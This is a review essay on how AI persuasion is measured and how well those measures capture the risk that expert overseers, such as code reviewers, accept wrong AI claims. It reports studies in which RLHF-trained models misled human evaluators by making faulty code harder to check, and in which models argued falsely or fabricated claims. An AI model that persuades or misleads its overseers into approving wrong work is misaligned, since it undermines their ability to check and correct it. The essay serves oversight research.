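# Methods for measuring AI persuasion and their validity for oversight risk

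## What a persuasion measure must capture about an overseer

Persuasion means changing what a person believes, judges or does by communicating with them. Scholars have studied it for decades, and since ChatGPT came out in 2022, a new branch of research has studied persuasion by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In a typical experiment, a model writes a message to people or converses with them, and researchers check whether those people then agree more with a policy, give to a charity, or pick a different answer to a question. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and finds that the models often persuade about as well as humans do, and sometimes better.

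Most of this research is about persuading voters, patients or customers. The people who check AI systems can be persuaded too, and much of AI oversight depends on them. Raters compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model to produce more of what the raters approved (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Engineers review AI-written code before it goes into a product. Before a company releases a new model, someone reads the evidence that it is safe. Automatic tests cover part of this work, but a person who can say no has to check the rest. An AI that can talk that person into accepting false claims weakens the check, possibly without anyone noticing.

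Suppose an engineer's program crashes on certain inputs. A coding agent, an AI system that can edit and run code by itself, proposes a fix, claims that the fix is correct, and explains why. The engineer has to accept or reject that claim. She is an expert overseer, meaning a person with relevant technical training whose job is to check an AI system's claims or work and accept or reject them.

Her situation is already common. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries who had reviewed AI-written changes. About 61% said they want more evidence for such changes than for a colleague's. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers are self-reports, so they can't show whether the wary reviewers let fewer bad fixes through.

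### The quantity to measure

The engineer can err by accepting a fix that doesn't work or by rejecting one that does. False acceptance means accepting a wrong claim, and true acceptance means accepting a correct one. To count either, a researcher needs ground truth, an independently known correct answer to compare with the engineer's judgment. For a software fix, this might be a long list of tests that the engineer never sees.

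The risk from persuasion is the rise in false acceptance that the AI's arguments cause:

P(accept, given a wrong claim and AI argument) − P(accept, given a wrong claim and no argument)

P stands for probability, so the first term is the chance that she accepts a bad fix when the AI has argued for it, and the second is the chance that she accepts the same bad fix when it hasn't. Beside this belongs the same difference for right claims:

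P(accept, given a right claim and AI argument) − P(accept, given a right claim and no argument)

Some invented numbers show why one difference isn't enough. Suppose the engineer judges 100 wrong fixes and 100 right ones.

| | Wrong fixes accepted | Right fixes accepted | All acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Arguments make her readier to say yes | 35 | 85 | 120 |
| Arguments mislead her | 35 | 70 | 105 |
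| Arguments help her check | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If a study recorded only how often she went along with the AI, the arguments would count as persuasive in all three lower rows, because total acceptances rise in each. But in the bottom row she has become a better overseer, because the explanations led her to the evidence and she now catches bad fixes that she used to miss.

So persuading someone of a truth is no failure of oversight. If the fix works, the engineer doubted it, and the AI's explanation brought her round, then the review ended where it should. What would be worrying is if an equally fluent explanation of a broken fix had brought her round just as easily, and only the figure for wrong claims can reveal that. (A standard calculation turns the two acceptance rates into a measure of discrimination, how well she tells right claims from wrong ones, and a separate measure of acceptance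 bias, her general readiness to accept.)

The pattern in the row where both rates rise has occurred in an experiment. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people worked through decision tasks with an AI about as accurate as they were. They accepted both correct and incorrect recommendations more often when the AI explained them.

Damage also depends on how many wrong claims the overseer receives, so neither difference predicts it alone. A rise of 15 percentage points in false acceptance lets through seven or eight more bad fixes if 50 in 1,000 are bad, and 75 more if 500 are. Experimenters often make about half of their claims wrong to get enough cases to count, and the overall error rate they measure applies only to that mixture.

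### How an experiment isolates the argument

Real code reviews are plentiful, but it is hard to tell from them whether an AI's description persuaded the reviewer. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers respond faster to AI-written changes with better-structured descriptions. As the paper warns, however, those descriptions may accompany simpler changes or better code, so the faster responses may not be due to persuasion. Speed is also hard to interpret. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that researchers have tentatively read a quick merge as a sign of either superficial review or confidence.

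Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly choose which engineers see the AI's argument, so the two groups differ in skill, mood and workload only by chance, and with enough engineers these differences roughly average out. The group that doesn't see the argument is in the control condition. The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between the groups, here the number of extra bad fixes per hundred that engineers accept because the AI argued for them.

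What the control group receives matters as much as the randomization. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), programmers in the experimental group received five machine-generated fixes for each bug, one correct and four plausible but wrong. The control group received only the location of the faulty line. This design is sound for measuring how a supply of candidate fixes affects programmers, but measuring the effect of an argument would require showing both groups the same fix and giving only one group the argument.

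An experiment that gets all this right can still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what the researcher wants to measure. If the engineer rates an explanation as "very convincing", the researcher learns something about the explanation but little about whether she would merge the fix. Noels and colleagues apply this distinction to the whole literature. They count changes in belief, attitude or behavior as direct evidence of persuasion, and treat ratings of a message's quality or its source's credibility as proxies, on which a message can score well without changing anyone's mind.

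The problem appeared in software research well before today's chatbots. *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"* (2014) criticized an experiment in which developers rated how acceptable various bug fixes were. It argued that developers who didn't know the codebase and had perhaps half an hour per bug could hardly tell whether a fix was correct, so they were rating whether the code "looks good". This is serious for an overseer, because a persuasive argument can make a broken fix look good.

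### Persuasion and over-reliance

The engineer can also approve a bad fix without anyone arguing for it, because she is busy and the agent has usually been right. Researchers call this over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect, or handing the system a decision when that is inappropriate. This definition does not specify a cause. Persuasion is one possibility, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) mentions two others, user error and a wish to avoid responsibility for the decision.

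Habit also seems to make overseers more likely to approve an AI's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code, over 11,429 reviews, and found that as they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same period, so a general loosening of standards doesn't explain the rise. Approval rates alone can't show how many of the extra approvals were mistakes, but better arguments seem an unlikely explanation for the increase.

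The difficulty of the code matters too. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted or rejected a proposed revision. More complex code led developers to accept more of the wrong revisions, but labeling the revision as human or AI work made no statistically supported difference.

The best-known demonstration of rising false acceptance also belongs here, at least in part. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a coding model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, which stood in for the quick checks that human evaluators make. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers determined whether each program was actually correct with a much larger set of tests,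 averaging 34 per problem. Among problems that the model got wrong both before and after this training, the students' false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

That is close to the engineer's task and a worrying result. But the students saw a problem and a program, with no explanation attached. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests that the students wrote, which is how they got through. (In a second task, on reading comprehension, the model did argue for its answers, and false acceptance rose there too. Both versions of the model argued, however, so the comparison is between worse and better arguments, with no group that saw none.)

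An experiment needs at least three conditions to separate persuasion from over-reliance. One group of engineers sees only the fix, a second also sees a bare statement that the fix is correct, and a third sees the fix, the statement and the argument. The difference between the first two groups measures how far people take the AI's word, and the difference between the second and third measures persuasion by argument. Many experiments leave out the second condition, so they measure the two effects as one number. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) includes it. Participants got an AI's prediction alone, or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, and the researchers scored their decisions against ground truth and counted how often they followed the AI.

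*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the target quantity. In its third experiment, 420 psychology undergraduates answered two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and then received AI advice on five of them. The last of the five was always the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advice on it was always wrong. The advice was randomly assigned to be either a conversation of up to five minutes or a single line naming an answer without reasons.

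After the conversation, 42% of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% after the bare hint. The researchers estimated from students' stated confidence that about 3% would have switched by chance. So very roughly 14 points come from the AI's say-so and another 25 from the conversation. Argument probably doesn't account for all 25 points. A conversation takes more time and attention than a one-line hint, and the instructions described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant", which may have made some students less willing to follow it.

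The last question involved only wrong advice, so the comparable figure for right advice has to come from the earlier questions, which give a rough estimate. Among students who never learned whether their answers were correct, students agreed with the AI after a conversation 81% of the time when its answer was true and 48% when it was false, compared with 25% and 32% after a bare hint. On those figures, conversation raised acceptance of true answers by 56 points and of false answers by 16. This comparison was exploratory, and the two sets of questions weren't matched, because when the AI disagreed with a student and was right, the student had started out confidently wrong. Still, these results are less bleak than those from the last question alone, and a study that tested only wrong claims would have missed them.

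### Five ways a study can differ from the overseer's task

A result found with psychology students answering physics puzzles may not hold for an engineer reviewing a fix. A result transfers if it holds for a different group, task or setting from the one studied, and random assignment does not guarantee that it will. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) cites the usual list of what may vary between studies: persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. For oversight, it helps to split the treatment into the claim at issue and the AI's role, which makes five points of difference.

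A persuasion measure must first capture who the overseer is. Our engineer reads code for a living and may know this program well. The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could at least program, but most persuasion experiments recruit members of the public. Expertise might protect her from persuasion, or it might only make her more confident, and we can't tell which from results on lay people.

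The kind of claim also matters. Whether a fix works has a correct answer, but many experiments ask about policy questions that don't. Claims also differ in how much listeners can use their own knowledge to judge them. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI changed people's answers less often when they were more confident in their first answer.

The measure should record a decision, since that is what the engineer produces. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, before and after an AI argued against it. The researchers varied how warm the AI's tone was and whether it fitted its explanations to the person's context. These cues shifted people's confidence in the experts without detectably shifting their decisions. Measuring only confidence would therefore have suggested an effect on oversight that was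 not detected in the decisions.

The setting covers time, tools, stakes and feedback. The engineer can run the code, look things up and ask a colleague, and a bad call may cost her company money. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, told participants not to consult outside sources. Their results also show that feedback matters. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them on the last question 21% of the time, compared with 67% for an AI that had been right four times. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. An engineer may not learn for months, if ever, that a fix was bad, so her situation is closer to that of the students who got no feedback.

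Finally, a measure must account for the AI's role. Jones and colleagues instructed their model to persuade and authorized it to give false information. The engineer's agent is explaining its own work, probably without such instructions. Noels and colleagues count only intentional attempts as persuasion, which suits experiments where the researcher writes the instructions. For the engineer, though, a false acceptance does the same damage whether someone told the agent to mislead her or its training merely rewarded explanations that people approve. Testing a model under orders to deceive shows what it can do, but measuring how often an ordinary coding agent would argue that way requires a separate test.

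## Survey experiments that measure attitude shift

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100, talk with an AI that argues for it, then rate their agreement again. The change between the two ratings is the attitude shift. These experiments assign people at random, and many are very large, so they measure attitude shift well. It is less clear whether attitude shift has much to do with oversight decisions, such as an engineer approving a broken fix.

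### From two ratings to a treatment effect

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated one randomly assigned policy on three sliders. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), who reused the procedure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, print the three questions: whether the participant opposes or supports the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the second answer, so that 70 becomes 30, and average the three. Answers of 30, 70 and 36 therefore give a starting score of 32.

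She also writes a few sentences explaining her view. A computer then randomly assigns her to a treatment or to the control group. In the main treatment, she has a conversation of two to ten turns with an AI instructed to persuade her to support the policy. Some participants read a fixed AI-written message instead. Afterwards, everyone answers the same three questions. If she now enters 45, 60 and 50, her rating is 45 and her attitude shift is 13 points.

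The AI may not have caused all 13, because ratings also move without any persuasion. Researchers therefore compare groups:

treatment effect = mean final rating in the treatment group − mean final rating in the control group

With invented averages:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 50 | 61 | +11 |
| Control chat | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The treatment effect is 61 − 52 = 9 points. (Papers often call these "percentage points", although they are just points on the slider.)

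Real groups rarely start out exactly equal, so researchers usually fit a regression that corrects for the first rating:

final rating = a + b × treated + c × first rating + error

"Treated" is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for the rest, and b is the treatment effect. Suppose the treatment group had started at 52 instead of 50. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated c at 0.70 in their data. With that value, the two-point difference at the start accounts for 1.4 of the 9 points, leaving an effect of 7.6.

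The control group matters most when the AI argues against whatever the person said first. Someone whose first answer happened to be unusually low will tend to give a higher one next time, which looks like persuasion if the AI was arguing for a higher one. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had the AI argue against the person's first answer in most conversations. Their comparisons between randomly assigned groups give clean estimates of persuasion, but they caution that their before-and-after changes do not.

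In some experiments the control group chats with an AI about something neutral, and in others it watches an unrelated video. A neutral chat is the better comparison if talking to a chatbot might shift opinion by itself. *DeliberationBench* (2026) included a neutral chat partly for this reason, since half of its twelve topics concerned people's dealings with chatbots.

Dropout can also bias the comparison if one treatment causes more people to leave than another. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. Their main results held when they assumed that everyone who left had kept their original view.

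### Information and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, conversing with a model changed people's attitudes more than reading a message it wrote. A conversation with GPT-4o had an effect 2.94 points (41%) larger than that of a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%).

It isn't clear that the back-and-forth itself made the conversations more persuasive. They averaged seven turns and nine minutes, enough for far more argument than fits in 200 words. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between single messages and interactive exchanges, but with only eight of the former and four of the latter, it could easily have missed one. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that an AI still reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories when it sent a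 single message tailored to their reasons for believing instead of holding a conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomized how the AI argued. One prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others described strategies such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or drawing out the listener's views first. The most effective prompt, which told the AI to supply facts and evidence, moved people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the prompt with no strategy.

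This suggested that the amount of information explained the persuasion, so the researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.76. But the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the data fit anything from almost no relationship to an almost perfect one. The interval is so wide because the calculation compares averages for only eight prompts, even though thousands of people took part. The estimated slope is more precise, at 0.30 points of persuasion per extra claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). However, the prompts differed in more than the number of claims they produced. For instance, the information prompt also included instructions to anticipate misconceptions and build a logical case, which might persuade people regardless of the number of claims.

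Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried to reproduce the advantage of the information prompt on newer models, with 19,145 people and two US policies, but found no overall gain. The prompt seemed to make Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, and GPT-4.1 also did worse with it. (These points measure the percentage of people who end up on the AI's side, so they can't be compared with the slider figures.) Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. This result is only a correlation, and it uses ratings of how prominent the evidence was, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims. Together, the findings suggest that asking a model for facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive, though a link between persuasion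 and the number of claims remains plausible.

The persuasive conversations were also less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, a second model with web search rated the accuracy of each claim, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate under the information prompt and 78% under the other prompts. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

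The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by making things up. When explicitly told to fabricate information, one model made more false claims but was not detectably more persuasive. The false claims look more like a by-product of making so many claims. This is hardly reassuring for an overseer, because listeners didn't penalize the false claims either.

### AI against human persuaders

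A ten-point attitude shift is hard to interpret without a comparison. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who had good reason to try hard. In three attitude experiments, 4,055 participants held 16,088 text conversations, most about one of ten UK policies. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic.

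| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited lay people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament began with 1,154 lay people, and only about the top tenth went on to face the AI. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers in each group could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, but no group matched the AI on average.

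Forty-three debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They came back making more factual claims. Their effect rose by about one point, which could be chance. (The 4.1-point lead in the last row is over the coached debaters in the same experiment. On the same basis, the lead before coaching was 6.0.)

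The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. In the first experiment, the AI had replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under the limits, the AI's lead fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants also rated the limited AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it. These ratings fell much further than those for enjoyment or feeling understood.

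This is better evidence for the role of volume than the earlier correlation, because the researchers changed volume directly. It still doesn't isolate the number of claims, since length and delay changed together and a shorter reply also has less room for explanation and replies to objections. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, though, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% when only accurate claims were counted.

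Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. This is the closest result in these experiments to the engineer's problem, but it doesn't give a false acceptance rate, because nobody asked participants to judge the claims one by one or gave them any means of checking.

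### Demand effects

All these figures are valid only if people report what they think. Participants might instead give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. The before-and-after design seems to encourage this, because participants answer the same question twice with an obvious attempt to persuade them in between. The control chat doesn't correct for it, because people who have just chatted about a nonpolitical topic have no hint about which way to change their answers. Any demand effect therefore appears only in the treatment group and inflates the difference between the groups.

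None of these experiments directly measures how much participants change their answers to oblige the researcher. A researcher could measure this by telling a random half of participants that people usually agree more after the conversation, telling the other half that people usually agree less, and comparing the two groups. More often, researchers hide the study's purpose. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), for example, compared chatbots that framed the same facts around different values and didn't draw participants' attention to the framing. That may reduce obliging answers, but it doesn't show how much they affect the results.

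Hackenburg and colleagues argue indirectly that at least some of the AI's effect was real persuasion, because part of it remained months later, when participants had little reason to keep giving polite answers. This argument holds for the part that lasted, but the rest could have been either real persuasion that faded or just politeness.

Other experiments tell participants outright that the AI is there to persuade them. If people were changing their answers mostly to please the researchers, knowing this should make them change their answers more.

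### Disclosing persuasive intent

In July 2026 Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot used the information prompt from the 2025 experiments, which includes an instruction not to reveal that its goal was to persuade. A third of participants got no notice. Another third saw a card before the chat, and a banner during it, stating that their partner was an AI. For the last third, the card also stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the policy it would argue for, and quoted the start of its prompt.

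| What participants saw | Average shift toward the AI's position (points) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than about two points in either direction. Disclosing the intent halved the shift. People who were told the intent also reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads, and about twice as many openly disagreed with it in the chat.

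All three groups talked to the persuasive chatbot and there was no control group with a neutral chat, so the 12.6 points are a raw before-and-after change. Only the differences between groups are treatment effects. If two points of each group's change were drift unrelated to the chatbot's persuasion, disclosure would have cut the persuasive effect from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by about 59%.

This is fairly encouraging evidence about demand effects. Participants who knew exactly what the chatbot was trying to do changed their attitudes less, which is hard to explain if the shift came mainly from a wish to please. The evidence isn't decisive, because a prominent warning might itself suggest that the researchers wanted resistance, in which case part of the drop would be a demand effect in the other direction. Answers given to please the researchers probably don't account for most of the shift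 in these studies, but how much they add is still unknown.

The result for the label may matter more for the engineer. In every group, including the one with no notice, 98% or 99% of participants correctly said that they had talked to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the label. An engineer reviewing a coding agent's work already knows that its arguments come from an AI, and on this evidence that knowledge gives her little or no protection from them. Other facts about the source also seem to have little effect. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told 403 Americans that the same chatbot was either American or Chinese, and this made no detectable difference to how much their attitudes shifted.

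Knowing that an argument is a deliberate attempt to persuade seems to help, but it is harder to give reviewers that knowledge in a code review. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's instructions because they had written them. If an agent argues for bad fixes because its training rewarded convincing explanations, there may be no instruction to quote.

A general warning might be enough to reduce attitude shift. Orchinik and Rand told some participants only that language models can sound confident while being wrong, and that someone can prompt them to persuade and to present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the shift by 48%, and adding which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference. A company could easily add such a notice to its review tool, but an engineer might stop taking it in after a few hundred reviews. Rauchfleisch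 and Jungherr expect that their own disclosure might wear off with repetition.

More fundamentally, a smaller shift isn't necessarily safer. If a warning made the engineer equally suspicious of right and wrong claims, she would accept fewer of both. These experiments can't show whether a warning does this, because most of the policy questions they use have no correct answer.

Conspiracy theories come closer to having one, and there the result was different. In one condition of the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. It still reduced their conspiracy beliefs about as much as it did without the warning. The researchers planned samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting a halving of the effect, and nearly reached those sizes, so a drop like the one on policies would probably have shown up. The only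 change that substantially reduced the effect was instructing the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

Perhaps people discount a persuader when the evidence is mixed but still listen when it is strong, which would be good news for oversight. But the two experiments used different models and different people, and the disclosure in the policy experiment was much more pointed because it revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose. Settling this would require one experiment that uses the same warning for both true and false claims.

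### What a slider leaves out

The most serious limit of these experiments for oversight is that they use questions with no correct answer. Suppose an AI moves someone ten points toward supporting a higher minimum wage. She may have learned something important or been misled by invented statistics, and the measured shift is the same either way. Checking the accuracy of the AI's claims helps a little, but a policy can be good even if someone defends it badly.

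A slider also doesn't record a decision. A person who moves from 20 to 35 is still opposed, while one who moves from 45 to 55 switches to support, and an average shift of ten points could consist mostly of either kind of change. Some researchers report separately how many people switch sides. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who began opposed to the policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Switching sides is closer to an overseer's decision, but the participants' answers had no consequences. A participant with doubts could still enter 55, while an engineer with the same doubts might run another test before approving anything.

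Participants were also paid to take part, although in 2025 they could leave after two turns without losing any pay and stayed for seven on average. In the 2026 experiments, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Both teams led by Hackenburg doubt that people would give a political chatbot so much time outside a study. This is a major weakness for predicting elections, but it matters less for oversight, since reading the AI's explanation is the engineer's job. We can learn little from the surveys, though, about what happens when she can stop reading and run the code, or when she may have twenty more changes waiting and give this one two minutes.

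### What could carry over to an overseer

The effect of the number of claims on persuasion is the finding most worth testing on experts. A coding agent can attach thirty claims to a fix as easily as three, but the engineer has limited time to check them. If some are false, she will probably miss more of them when there are thirty.

How far this applies to her depends on why more claims persuade people, and Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. An engineer who knows the codebase should be less prone to that last mistake, and the AI's lead over humans was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the policy. Expertise helps less if claims arrive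 faster than anyone can check them. An experiment could show engineers the same correct and incorrect fixes with either three or thirty supporting claims, and count how many of each kind they accept.

Comparisons between models might also carry over. If people slightly overstate their attitude shift on sliders, they presumably do so for every model, and subtracting one model's effect from another's cancels much of the error. Chen and colleagues found that models ranked in a fairly stable order across the two policies they tested, with Claude models generally the most persuasive and Grok usually the least. In the 2026 UK experiments, which used different policies, a Claude model was also consistently the most persuasive.

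Versions of a single model can also differ in persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, the 3.5-point gap between the two releases of GPT-4o was larger than the gain the researchers predicted from training a model with a hundred times more computing power. A developer could run the same survey on each new version and treat a jump in persuasiveness as a reason to look more closely at how that version explains its own work. But the ranking of models depends on the prompt, as the drop for GPT-5 shows. It might also change with the subject, because arguing well about immigration takes different knowledge from defending a change to a payment system.

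The size of the shift does not carry over to oversight. It depends heavily on choices that researchers make for good reasons. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked policies on which AI had already proved persuasive, and the debaters in the 2026 experiments picked policies they expected to argue well. In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points. It was 15.9 for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, and 26.5 for those same combinations among people who were initially opposed. Each figure is a valid measure of a slightly different effect on political opinion, but points on a policy slider cannot be converted into a number of broken fixes approved.

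## Follow-up surveys that measure how long persuasion lasts

Most experiments on AI persuasion take the final rating within minutes of the conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, also did this, and acknowledges that it can't distinguish a lasting change of mind from temporary compliance. An engineer persuaded to approve a broken fix on Monday might change her mind by Friday. Whether that helps depends on how long the persuasion lasts and what she has done before she reconsiders.

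### Retention and drop-out

In a re-contact study, researchers invite participants back after weeks or months and ask the same questions again, with no further persuasion in between. They invite the control group too, because opinions drift with the news. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains:

retention = treatment effect at follow-up ÷ treatment effect right after the conversation

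If a conversation moved people 10 points and they are still 4 points above the control group a month later, retention is 40%.

Both effects should come from the same people. Those who answer a second survey may care more about the topic, and may have moved further in the first place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 100 participants are engaged. The conversation moves them 15 points, and they keep 9. The other half move 5 points and keep 1. All 50 engaged participants return for the follow-up, but only 10 of the others do. (The control group stays put throughout.)

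| Calculation | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, for all 100 people | 10.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Later effect among returners, immediate effect among everyone | 10.0 | 7.7 | 77% |
| Both effects among returners | 13.3 | 7.7 | 58% |
| Returners, reweighted | 10.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Everyone, assuming that those who left went back to their first view | 10.0 | 4.6 | 46% |

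Using the same people for both effects removes much of the error, but the estimate is still too high because people who returned retain more than those who left. Reweighting counts each of the ten unengaged returners five times, so that they also represent the forty who left. This works here because the researchers knew who was engaged and the ten resembled the forty. If people left for a reason that nobody measured, reweighting can't correct for it.

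Researchers can calculate bounds to show how much dropout could change the estimated effect. The simplest version assumes that everyone who dropped out went back to their original view. When one group returns at a higher rate than another, researchers often use Lee bounds. For example, if 80% of the AI group and 75% of the control group return, the researchers discard the surplus sixteenth of the AI group's answers. They calculate the effect once with the highest answers removed and once with the lowest removed instead. For people who would have returned from either group, the true effect should lie between the two results, provided that talking to the AI never made anyone less likely to return.

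Any error in the measured immediate effect carries over into the retention estimate. If a survey measures an effect of 10 points immediately and 4 points at follow-up, retention appears to be 40%. But if 2 of the initial 10 points were politeness that had worn off by the follow-up, real persuasion fell from 8 points to 4, and its retention was 50%.

### What the follow-ups found

The best-known early follow-up is from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes, while a control group chatted about something else. In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7).

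The researchers surveyed participants again after ten days and after two months, and detected no fading of the effect. The estimated change between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey was 0.03 points (−2.24 to 2.31), so even at the pessimistic end of the interval, only about a seventh of the effect would have been lost. The effect was still 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9) when they assumed that the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief.

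These figures come from the original version of the paper, before its data were corrected. *Science* issued an expression of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Meagan Phelan, summarizing the problems for the journal's publisher, said that the paper and its analysis code had applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. In their summary, they still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The main conclusion therefore appears to stand, though the exact figures may differ somewhat.

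Persuasion's effects on policy attitudes have faded much faster. Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o in the first of the team's 2025 experiments on UK political issues. In one set of conversations, 36% of the initial effect remained, and in a second set that covered many more issues, 42% remained. Both remaining effects were above zero (p < .001). The paper's main text gives no confidence intervals for these percentages, but the p-values imply that the interval around the 36% runs at most from about 15% to 57%.

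In September 2026, the team that had tested AI against expert humans followed up after a much longer interval. It invited back all its participants, whose conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier, with a median of ten. In the experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people answered again, about 69% of the original participants.

| Persuader | Effect right after (points) | Effect at follow-up (95% interval) | Retention |
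|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The AI still led the humans by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). Both intervals are wide enough to allow retention of about a quarter, so the results don't show that AI persuasion fades more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. Attitudes that people form with little thought tend to fade sooner. If the AI's long, rapid messages had worked by leaving people no time to think of objections, its effect would probably have faded sooner than the humans' did, but it showed no sign of doing so.

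People in the AI and human groups returned at similar rates, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers reweighted the data and when they calculated bounds on the effect. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up (publicly committed to a plan in advance), but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments.

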